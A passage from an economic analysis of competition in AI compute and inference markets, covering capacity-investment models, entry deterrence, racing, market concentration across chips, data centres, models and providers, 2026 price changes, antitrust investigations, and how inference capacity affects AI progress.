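Firms can also rent some chips at short notice. If they could rent unlimited capacity for 15 per unit after setting their prices, each could undercut the other and still serve every customer, so the price would fall to about 15 instead of 40. Real firms can't rent chips on a large scale during a shortage, but the more easily they can rent them, the less their earlier construction protects their profits.

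### Building to keep competitors out

An established firm might build extra capacity to discourage new competitors. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing firms can make entry unprofitable by holding enough capacity, even if they leave some of it idle while they face no competition.

In the previous example, suppose a newcomer must also pay a set-up cost of 400, perhaps to train a model. The established firm builds 50 units. If it will sell all 50 even when the newcomer enters, a newcomer that builds 20 can sell them at 30 each. Its revenue of 600 would only just cover the set-up cost and 200 for capacity, so it has no reason to enter. The established firm then earns 2,000, almost as much as the 2,025 it could earn if no one threatened to enter.

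Avinash Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979) examined how an established firm's earlier decisions affect what a newcomer expects. According to *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* by Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (1994), Dixit objected that Spence's threat may not be credible. Once the newcomer has built its 20 units, the established firm earns 1,500 by selling all its 50 units, but 1,600 by selling only 40. A newcomer that understands this will expect a price of 40 and a profit of 200.

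Allen and colleagues found that idle capacity can still deter entry if firms compete on price and need time to build. The established firm sometimes undercuts the newcomer, and spare capacity then lets it take more customers. In this case of the example, both firms vary their prices between 32 and 40, and the newcomer can't sell all 20 units when the established firm undercuts it. The newcomer's profit is between its profits in the other two cases.

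| What happens after entry | Newcomer's average revenue per unit of capacity | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Established firm sells all 50 units | 30 | 0 |
| Established firm cuts its sales to 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Both firms set prices, with fixed capacity | 32 | 40 |

With 55 units of capacity, the established firm could make entry unprofitable at any scale, even when both firms set prices. Without a competitor, it would sell only 50 units, because selling more would lower its revenue. The other five would be idle, but its profit would be 1,950, more than twice what each firm earns when two equal firms share the market.

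Allen and colleagues found that established firms are more likely to hold idle capacity when capacity is cheap and when they are more efficient than newcomers. When capacity is expensive, they are more likely to use any extra units they build. AI chips are expensive, so established firms could be trying to deter entry even if few of their chips sit idle.

Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, argues that a leader can profitably keep rivals out of a market by building early only under unrealistic assumptions, including that demand is certain and does not grow. In the example, if customers become willing to pay 30 more for each unit, a newcomer could build 32.5 units and earn about 656 after its set-up cost, even if the established firm sold all 55 of its own. To keep newcomers out of a growing market, the established firm would have to keep adding capacity before they do.

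Cloud companies' behaviour also fits this explanation poorly. Google has invested in Anthropic, whose models compete with its own, and rents it large amounts of computing capacity. A firm that wanted to keep competitors out would be unlikely to supply them with chips. However, Anthropic could otherwise rent from Amazon or Microsoft, so Google may prefer to profit from supplying it.

### Racing for most of the market

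Firms have a stronger reason to outspend each other if a small lead wins a disproportionate share of the market. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) argues that a slightly better AI platform may win such a share, so each company invests as much as it can afford, and most never recover the money.

In a simple model of this rivalry, two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. In equilibrium, each spends $25 billion, so together they spend half the prize. If the chances depend instead on the square of spending, a small lead matters more and each firm spends $50 billion. Together they spend the whole prize, and on average neither makes a profit.

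Firms respond to each other differently in a race than when they build first and set prices later. In a simple model of the race, a firm should spend more as its rival spends more, but only up to a point. It should spend about $21.6 billion if the rival spends $10 billion, and $24.7 billion if the rival spends $20 billion. If the rival spends $50 billion, the firm should cut back to about $20.7 billion because catching up has become too expensive.

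*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a related economic model in which developers race to release new AI models. Each firm prefers either to jump ahead of its rivals or to fall back, never just to keep pace. The firms release models more often than would maximise their joint profit, partly because each release takes customers from the others. But they release them less often than would be best for society, because customers receive much of the benefit. Racing can therefore be bad for the firms' investors without being wasteful overall.

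A race may also change how companies use the chips they already have. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide a given amount of compute between customers, safety work and research into more capable models. Competing for a commercial prize leads them to put more of it into research than they would under a common rule, and adding companies makes each one race harder. With a fixed number of chips, a more intense race would leave fewer for customers. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would use half their compute for research, so the model illustrates how a race could produce such a split but doesn't show that one did. Gan also takes the growth in computing power as given, so the model can't explain how many data centres companies build.

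Competition can even discourage expansion. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models how AI developers respond to energy costs. In this model, competition reduces developers' profit margins, which makes them more reluctant to pay for the energy that more capable AI needs. If the potential market is large enough, though, margins stay high enough for competing developers to keep expanding.

### Defensive spending and what executives say

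Some companies may build data centres mainly to protect the business they already have. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the large cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. It adds that such spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little.

Suppose a cloud company spends $50 billion on data centres and its annual profit rises by $1 billion. If it had not built them, it would have lost $6 billion a year in profit to a competitor. Compared with not building, the investment is worth $7 billion a year, a return of 14%. Compared with the company's profit before the investment, the gain is only 2% of the amount invested. If its competitors all do the same, each company may have made a sensible decision and still earn a poor return.

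Dario Amodei has warned that a shortage of compute could send Anthropic's customers to competitors. Gan also cites his concern that a company that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. These statements are evidence that fear of competitors influences decisions at one large buyer of compute.

Executives' remarks are weaker evidence of how much capacity the fear of rivals adds. Amodei also warned against overcommitting in the same remarks. The concern about slowing research is partly about how a company uses its chips, not just how many it has. Executives also have reasons to emphasise competition when they are raising money or explaining why they won't slow down. And a firm that fears losing customers might be following the ordinary capacity rule, or building first and competing on price later, or racing for most of the market.

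### Which explanation fits?

The explanations make different predictions about what companies do when a rival expands and how they use their new chips.

| Explanation | Response to a rival's expansion | Use of new chips | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build first, then set prices | Build somewhat less | Serving customers | All builders, if they judge demand correctly |
| Keep competitors out | Build before a newcomer can, then slow down once the threat has passed | Serving customers, with some possibly idle | Established firms |
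| Race for most of the market | Build more if the lead is within reach, or fall back | Improving models and serving customers | Mostly the leader |

A rise in expected demand would make many companies build at once even if none paid attention to the others, so their building at the same time doesn't show how they respond to rivals. A better test would look at how competitors respond when one company is delayed for a reason unrelated to demand, such as power equipment arriving late. If they ordered more chips to serve the customers it couldn't, that would support the model in which companies build first and set prices later, whereas slowing down because they felt less pressure would support a race. Such responses are hard to see because companies order years ahead, so researchers would need to look at new contracts and changes to old ones, not at finished buildings.

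OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to devote half or more of their compute to research and training, which gives some support to the idea of a race. Companies that competed only by selling more tokens from existing models would have less reason to do this. But better models also attract customers in markets where several companies can prosper, so devoting this much compute to research and training doesn't show that one company will take most of the sales.

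Current profits don't show whether the market is closer to the one Kreps and Scheinkman described or to a race, because companies are paying now for research and capacity that they expect to bring in revenue later. Profits would be more informative once growth slows. If several companies earn steady returns on their data centres, the market will look more like Kreps and Scheinkman's, but if one does well while others with similar capacity lose money, a race will seem the better explanation.

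## Concentration and entry in the market for AI inference

Reasoning models could make it harder for small firms to compete, because a firm needs more chips to serve the same number of customers. They could also make it easier because, as Ord suggests, size is less of an advantage when more of a firm's costs rise with its sales. The effect differs between the four main layers of the market.

| Layer | Examples | What a newcomer needs |
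|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia, Google | A competitive design, a manufacturer and software that programmers will use |
| Data-centre owners | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Sites, power and billions of dollars |
| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot | Training compute, data and expertise |
| Providers | Anthropic, Microsoft, Together AI | Rented chips and a model it is allowed to serve |

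Some firms work in several layers. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains its Gemini models and sells access to them. Together AI mainly serves open-weight models that other firms trained.

### Does costly inference favour large firms?

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion training a model. One sells 10 billion answers and the other sells 1 billion, so training costs the first developer 10 cents per answer and the second $1.

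| Inference cost per answer | Larger firm's total cost | Smaller firm's total cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.11 | $1.01 | 9.2 |
| $1 | $1.10 | $2.00 | 1.8 |
| $10 | $10.10 | $11.00 | 1.09 |

Whatever inference costs, the smaller firm pays 90 cents more per answer for training. If inference costs $10 per answer, the firm can make up the difference by running its model 9% more cheaply, but if inference costs a cent, even eliminating that cost wouldn't be enough. This supports Ord's suggestion for model developers, but not for providers that serve someone else's open-weight model, because they have no training cost to spread.

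Inference has economies of scale of its own, because a provider needs many simultaneous customers to fill a batch. If each chip in Epoch AI's example rack rents for $7 an hour, a million output tokens cost about $1.28 with 100 users and 21 cents with 869. But once a rack is full, more customers don't lower the cost. By this measure, a provider with ten busy racks can match the cost per token of one with a thousand.

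Large firms may still get cheaper chips. Until SpaceX cut its rates in the autumn, customers who rented small clusters of Blackwell chips paid at least a quarter more per chip per hour than customers who rented large clusters. A large provider can also pool demand from customers in different time zones and industries, which keeps its chips busy for more of the day.

### Who gets the chips

During a shortage, access to chips can matter more than their cost. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic planned to remove Claude Fable 5, then its best model, from its subscription plans and sell it only by the token, because it wasn't sure it had enough capacity (Willison 2026). OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar ability, and temporarily lifted a limit on how much subscribers could use it. Anthropic repeatedly postponed the change and finally kept Fable in its more expensive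 subscriptions. Willison attributed the reversal to competition from OpenAI and wondered whether Anthropic would have to take chips from training to serve these customers.

Spare capacity helped OpenAI compete, but Anthropic was large enough to respond. A small developer might not have been able to, because data-centre owners want customers who can commit to years of payments, and few start-ups can do that without wealthy investors.

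Even Anthropic depends on competitors for computing capacity. It rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all have their own AI models. Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products through lower prices, bundling or better access to compute (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*).

Having several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, because a supplier that treated it badly could lose a very large customer to a rival. The protection is weaker in a shortage, when every supplier may want the scarce chips for its own models. A start-up with a single supplier has less bargaining power whether or not chips are scarce, especially if it has adapted its software to that supplier's chips.

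The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models and have invested in the company, so they can profit when it does well. These ties make them less likely to cut off its supply of chips, but can also weaken their reasons to compete with it. The US Federal Trade Commission studied such partnerships in a January 2025 staff report (FTC, 2025).

### The inference bottleneck

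Many firms sell products that run on another company's model. For example, an independent coding tool might send its users' requests to a model developer that also sells one. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, argue that the developer could disadvantage the independent tool without charging it more. It could put the tool's requests further back in the queue, set lower usage limits or delay access to new features. If the model chooses which outside services to use, the developer could also steer the model towards its own services. Such treatment would be hard to prove, because outsiders can't see the queue and the developer can blame limited capacity or safety rules.

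Besanson and Celani call an inference service "cognitive infrastructure" when it meets three conditions:

- Other firms' products depend on it, and switching would be costly or would make those products worse.
- The company that controls it also competes with those firms.
- That company can give them worse speed, features or access while its published prices look neutral.

A model developer that gives an independent tool bad service loses some token sales, so doing this isn't always profitable. Suppose the developer earns $20 a month from each user of the independent tool and $50 from each user of its own. When slow responses drive a user away, the developer loses $20, and it gains $50 only if that user switches to its own tool. Slowing the independent tool is profitable only if more than 40% of the departing users switch. Many users will choose tools that use other developers' models if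 those are good, so the risk of deliberately bad service is greatest where one model is clearly the best for a particular job.

Besanson and Celani propose detecting discrimination through repeated tests that compare the developer's own products with those of outside customers in the same region, at the same load and on the same service tier. Auditors would measure delays, errors and refused requests. One measure is the 95th-percentile delay, which only one request in 20 exceeds. If this was 2.0 seconds for the developer's product and 2.4 for an outside customer's, the gap would be 20%. They suggest flagging a gap of more than about 15% over seven days, unless the developer has documented an objective reason for it.

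A developer's own product may respond faster for legitimate reasons, such as running in the same building as the model or reusing cached text. An independent tool may also be slower because it pays only for standard speed. OpenAI's "Fast mode" runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. It would be discrimination if OpenAI gave its own products the faster service on better terms, but an outsider would struggle to check this because a company doesn't publish what it charges itself.

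Besanson and Celani report no measured case, so they describe a risk, not an established practice. The most convincing evidence would be a gap that appears soon after a developer launches a competing product and persists even when the developer has spare chips. If customers then moved to the developer's product, that would show the gap had affected competition. Such evidence is harder to find during a shortage, because developers have to limit some customers' use anyway.

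As a remedy, Besanson and Celani propose requiring developers who meet all three conditions to give outside customers the same quality of service as their own products, keep records of how their models choose between services, and offer similar customers similar terms.

### Entry during 2025

Much of the evidence for easy entry comes from OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 providers there in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. During 2025 the number of model developers rose from 43 to 85. These totals are cumulative, so they don't fall when a firm leaves. Some services do close, such as GitHub Models, which let programmers use several companies' models through one interface until it shut down in the summer of 2026.

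Most of the newcomers worked with open-weight models. By December 2025, only ten of the 85 developers specialised in closed models, which other firms cannot serve without the developer's permission, and that number had not changed since April. Entry was therefore much easier for firms that published their models or served other firms' published models than for firms that wanted to sell a closed model.

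Price competition was also stronger among open-weight models. Over 30 days in late 2025, at least ten providers offered each of 14 open-weight models, although 137 others had only one provider. Among models with similar scores on an index of benchmark results, open-weight ones cost 87% to 90% less than closed ones. In a given week, providers changed prices on about 10.5% of open-weight usage, compared with 0.9% of closed usage.

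Providers of the same open-weight model differ in speed. About 14% of them generated tokens more than five times as fast as the slowest provider of that model, and faster providers tended to charge more. A newcomer can download the same parameters as its rivals but needs good chips and engineers to match their service.

Closed models can also have several sellers, but this doesn't necessarily lower prices. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that five services all sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price. They infer that Anthropic set that price.

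#### How long leaders last

The leading models on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. None of the ten most popular in December had existed in February, and together those ten accounted for about 60% of use. The leading company changed too. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at about 50% early on, Google's reached just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took the lead after it released a cheap coding model in August.

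However, turnover among models overstates turnover among companies, because customers who switch models may stay with the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of that model grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, and other companies' models lost hardly any use.

Concentration also depends on the type of work. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25% each give an index of 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Demirer and colleagues found values of 3,000 to 5,000 for many uses, including programming and health. For translation the index approached 8,000, about the same as in a market split 89% to 11% between two firms. The index for all uses together was much lower, because different companies led in different kinds of work.

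Customers may also be slow to switch. Just over half of the firms in Microsoft's Azure data used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did more than 90% of their work with one model. OpenAI supplied nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time, so these figures are weak evidence of how readily firms switch between developers, but they suggest that firms try other models more often than they rely on them.

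### Why customers pay for closed models

Customers use open-weight models surprisingly little, given how much cheaper they are. Nagle and Yue found that closed models made up about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, at roughly six times the price of open models. That price gap explains why open models accounted for about a fifth of tokens but only 4% of revenue.

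Open-weight and closed models differed much less in measured ability than in price. Weighted by use, open-weight models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on the GPQA science questions. The average time the best open-weight models took to match the best closed model's GPQA score fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers used open-weight models 63% to 88% less than closed ones, even after adjusting for price and benchmark scores.

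The open-weight model Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost about a tenth as much. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

To estimate the cost of such choices, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that had a cheaper open-weight alternative with a higher benchmark score. They calculated that if customers had switched to the alternatives, average prices would have fallen by about 70% and average scores would have risen by 14%. In a market worth an estimated $35.1 billion in 2025, this would have saved customers $24.8 billion.

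That figure is probably too high because it assumes that customers would buy the same number of tokens from either model. An open-weight model that costs a sixth as much per token but generates three times as many tokens would halve the cost of a task rather than cut it by five-sixths. Nagle and Yue also note that customers could have made some of the savings by switching to newer closed models.

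They suggest several other reasons why customers stay with closed models. Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in practice, such as reliability. Companies may have spent months adapting their software to one model, or may want an established supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. Some may distrust Chinese models or not know that cheaper alternatives exist. The data can't separate these explanations, but they affect competition differently. If closed models are better at real work, their developers have to keep improving them to justify the price. If customers stay because switching is difficult, developers can charge more even after their models lose their lead.

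#### The limits of OpenRouter data

The open-weight share is uncertain. Demirer and colleagues state in their introduction that it stayed below 30%, but their detailed results show it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then returning to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue report a range of 15% to 30% over a period that includes August. The two studies' figures may differ because they treat free versions of models differently.

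OpenRouter also handles only about 1% of the market, by Nagle and Yue's estimates. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably try new models more readily than most companies do. The market as a whole may therefore be more concentrated than usage on OpenRouter. But the data leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, so the true open-weight share could be higher.

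### What changed in 2026

Price competition spread to closed models during 2026. This table gives prices per million tokens. Willison's posts record most of the changes, and some rows compare a model with its successor.

| Models | Earlier price (input / output) | Later price (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
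| Claude Haiku 4.5, then Haiku 5.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5, then Fable 5.2 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 |

OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra in July, only three weeks after releasing them. Axios notes that price cuts often come months after a launch. OpenAI gives figures for two of the efficiency gains behind the cuts. One lowered the cost of serving the model by 20%, and the other made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together these would reduce costs by about 30%, so Luna's 80% price cut must also reflect other savings or a lower profit margin.

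By November, the cheapest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, at least for shorter prompts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models also cost the same as each other. Identical prices can mean that firms are competing hard or that they are avoiding a price war. Competition is the more likely explanation here because the prices matched after falling, by 90% in the case of Anthropic's cheapest model.

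Google, by contrast, raised its prices. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the increase took effect on 1 December, as Google had announced in advance. It brought the two models level with Claude Opus 5.5 per token, but Argon may still be cheaper to use. Running Artificial Analysis' benchmarks with Argon cost $2,407 at the introductory price. At double the price, that would be $4,814, compared with $5,324 for GPT-6 Astra and $8,708 for Opus 5.5. The increase is therefore weak evidence that Google can charge what it likes, though a low introductory price can attract customers who later find it inconvenient to leave.

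#### Open-weight models near the top

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index of ability, behind Claude Opus 5.5 (58) but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon (all 53). Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and a month later it led the open-weight models on another Artificial Analysis index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). By then the gap to the best closed model had widened, because Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026).

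Kimi K3.1 Pro was much less of a bargain than the open-weight models of 2025. At launch it cost $2 for input and $10 for output, which was a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra and half that of Opus 5.5, but the same as Argon's introductory price. The discount relative to the most capable models had therefore shrunk from the usual 90% or so to between zero and 80%. Other providers couldn't yet serve the model, so its launch price didn't reflect competition between them.

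Publishing a model's parameters doesn't always let everyone sell it freely. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year. When Moonshot published K3 in July, seven providers offered it on OpenRouter, and most charged the same price as Moonshot, though prices may have varied more later. Terms like these could let a developer limit competition among the largest providers of its model.

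Chinese developers also have fewer chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares only two sites, so the national gap may be larger or smaller.

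Open-weight models let Chinese developers compete despite this gap, because American providers can serve them on American chips. A shortage of chips in China limits how many customers Moonshot can serve itself, but not how many people use its models. But other providers collect much of the revenue, which may be why Moonshot wants agreements with the largest ones. Moonshot still needs its own chips to train its next model.

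### Which layers are concentrated?

Serving open-weight models is the least concentrated layer of the market, with dozens of competing providers, and a newcomer can rent what it needs. Providers of closed models have much less freedom, because the developer decides who may sell its model and can set the price.

A few developers make the best closed models, but they often overtake each other, and they cut prices sharply in 2026. Open-weight alternatives follow within months. This layer is concentrated at any one time, but no company's lead looks secure.

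The data centre business is harder to enter. A handful of companies own the largest data centres, and most leading developers depend on these companies. Scarce electricity and long construction times protect them from new competitors, although SpaceX has become a major supplier, which shows that a company with enough money can enter.

Chips appear to be the most concentrated layer. Nvidia's Blackwell racks alone made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's other chips add to its share. Many programmers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software, which makes it harder for customers to switch suppliers. Google's chips are an important alternative, and Anthropic uses them on a large scale.

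#### Investigations by competition authorities

Nvidia also faces several investigations. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia control an important distribution channel and use it to harm rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. If Nvidia favoured its own chips on the site, the most competitive layer of the market could become more dependent on chip supply, the most concentrated layer.

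The Justice Department is also conducting a longer-running investigation into how Nvidia sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. It is separately examining Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, which makes chips and serves open-weight models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. Officials want to know whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). France's competition authority said in July that its own investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

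The Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses its processor designs to many chip companies. Bologa describes concerns that Arm could use its control of these designs against those companies as it starts to compete with them in data-centre chips. Anthropic faces the same kind of conflict with its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it.

European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open, but they may lack the power to block Nvidia from buying the company. EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in annual sales within the EU, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. In 2024 the EU reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small software company, even though it also fell below the threshold. Nvidia challenged that review, and the European Court of Justice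 is due to rule in December 2026. A ruling for Nvidia could make it harder for the EU to intervene when a large AI firm buys a small company that the firm's competitors depend on.

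## Whether more inference capacity speeds up AI progress

New capacity can make AI more useful without making any model better. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems using a million tokens on each, and solves another ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens. With enough new chips, its owner can let it use ten million tokens per problem, and it will solve 50%. If a developer instead trains a better model that solves 50% with only a million tokens, that model might solve 60% with ten million.

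Inference capacity can also help developers build better models. Customers' payments fund research, and developers can move chips from serving customers to research. Developers also use inference to generate training data and to run AI agents that do part of the research.

### What new chips add to an existing model

The growth of capacity limits how fast compute per task can rise across the whole market. If capacity grows by a factor of g each year and the number of tasks stays the same, a tenfold rise in compute per task takes

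log 10 ÷ log g years.

At Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of 3.4-fold growth, that is about 1.9 years. The table compares this with the two growth rates Li found for the year to mid-2026.

| Measure of capacity | Growth per year | Years to tenfold | Years to a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 2.6 times | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Inference for a model of fixed size | 3.4 times | 1.9 | 3.8 |
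| Inference for agents | 4.6 times | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Raising compute per task tenfold takes longer if the number of tasks also grows. If the number of tasks doubles in the meantime, capacity has to grow 20-fold, which takes about 2.4 years at 3.4-fold growth a year. If the number of tasks grows 3.4-fold a year, compute per task never rises. Better algorithms shorten the wait. If they cut the computation needed for a given result threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, capacity effectively grows about tenfold a year, and the wait falls to a year if the number of tasks stays constant. Part of the threefold saving, however, comes from better models.

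The gain from a tenfold rise in inference compute depends on the task. On OpenAI's o1 chart, the gain was about 30 points, so compute growth of 3.4-fold a year would add about 16 points a year. At the rates in the UK government's study, the same growth would add about six points a year on FrontierMath and almost nothing on HealthBench.

A developer would need more inference capacity to give everyone ten times as much compute, but it can use far more on a few tasks without waiting, by concentrating its existing chips on them. OpenAI did this when it ran 10,000 agents on one Millennium Prize Problem.

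### Customers pay for research

Until recently, investors paid for much of the research at the leading AI companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's optimistic projections in December 2025 were for revenue of $4.5 billion that year and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. On those figures, customers covered about 46% of its spending. In the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports, revenue was $33.2 billion and the operating loss was $1.3 billion, so customers covered about 96%.

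That money has paid for a much larger research programme. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been roughly tripling each year.

Selling inference can pay for a lot of research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If an extra dollar spent on capacity had earned that average, it would have left $5.80 for research and other expenses.

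Extra capacity probably earns less than this, and it brings in new revenue only if a shortage of chips was limiting sales. Investors might also have paid for some of the research without the revenue, as they did in 2025. But few investors could cover compute bills of $40 billion a year for long, so sales have become more important as research has grown more expensive.

### Chips that serve customers aren't doing research

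A chip can't be used for research while it is answering a customer's question. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of compute equally between customers and research. If sales rise and it moves 20 units to customers, research falls from 50 units to 30. If the extra revenue lets the developer rent another 40 units for research a year later, research rises to 70. In that case, serving more customers slows research in the first year and speeds it up afterwards. In a shortage, the developer might wait much longer for the new chips.

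The available estimates suggest that research and training still get at least half of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer and period | Serving customers | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Less than half | More than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Roughly 40–50% | Roughly 50–60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About 27% | Most of the rest |

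The 2025 range for Anthropic is an estimate based on two figures in Epoch AI's documentation. Cloud companies' sales of Anthropic's models brought in 20% to 25% of its inference revenue and used roughly 10% of its total compute. If its other sales used the same amount of compute per dollar of revenue, all inference took 40% to 50% of its total compute. The 2026 figure comes from the company's accounts and may define the categories differently, so the fall from 2025 is uncertain.

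Better figures may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how developers allocate compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their agents.

"Research and training" also covers much more than producing the next model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, use most of their research compute for experiments and other work outside final training runs. More research capacity can therefore speed up progress by letting a developer test more ideas, even if its final training run stays the same size.

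#### How easily chips can move

Developers can't move all their chips freely between the two uses, because cloud companies may control some of them. Cloud companies controlled roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models on its own separate compute, which Epoch AI estimates may be up to about a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from those sales since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, so the sales no longer help fund OpenAI's research in this way.

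Companies can also rent chips to each other. SpaceX says in its share-sale filing, quoted in Willison (2026), that it can use its compute for its own AI, including the Grok 5 model then in training, while renting some of it to others. A chip that SpaceX rents to Anthropic may slow Grok's development and speed up Claude's. The effect on the industry depends on which company makes better use of the chip.

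A leading developer can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold, from the equivalent of 384,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, while the world's total roughly tripled. OpenAI's fleet was still no more than about 13% of the computing power Nvidia had sold, so the leading developers could keep outgrowing the total for some time if other users gave up chips or bought fewer new ones.

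### How models produce training material

Reasoning models learn from their own attempts at problems, and producing those attempts takes inference compute. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 hard practice problems on any one attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, it solves about 150 of them at least once, and with 160 attempts, about 800. Training can reinforce a successful attempt only if the model produces one, so in this example ten times the compute gives the developer about five times as many hard problems to learn from.

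Models can also write text for training a new base model, which is the model a developer builds before training it to reason. Ord suggests that a shortage of high-quality text has held back this stage of training. A developer could use a model that reasons at length to write many proofs or programs, then test them and keep the best. The developer could also use the model to remove poor documents from existing training data.

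A more ambitious method is called "iterated distillation and amplification". The developer gives a model a lot of inference compute so that it performs better than usual, then trains a new model to produce equally good answers with little or no extra compute. The developer then repeats both steps with the new model.

DeepMind used it for AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go. The system's neural network suggested promising moves and evaluated positions, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. In Ord's account, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It reached its peak after 40 days and 29 million games against itself.

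The final system had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Training gave the network professional-level skill, but it still needed search to play far better than people. Even successful distillation may therefore leave a large advantage to whoever can pay for inference.

A game of Go has a clear winner, which makes it easy to tell good play from bad. Mathematics and programming often have similar checks, but many other tasks don't, and a model trained on its own unchecked mistakes may learn to repeat them. Ord adds that each round of training could also need a larger model or take too long. He notes that by October 2025 no developer was known to have repeated AlphaGo Zero's success with a language model.

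### Where the gains from reasoning came from

If the first reasoning models improved mainly because they learned to use longer answers, their success depended on inference capacity in a way that earlier progress did not. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* builds on an earlier comparison in which he tried to isolate how much of the improvement came from longer answers.

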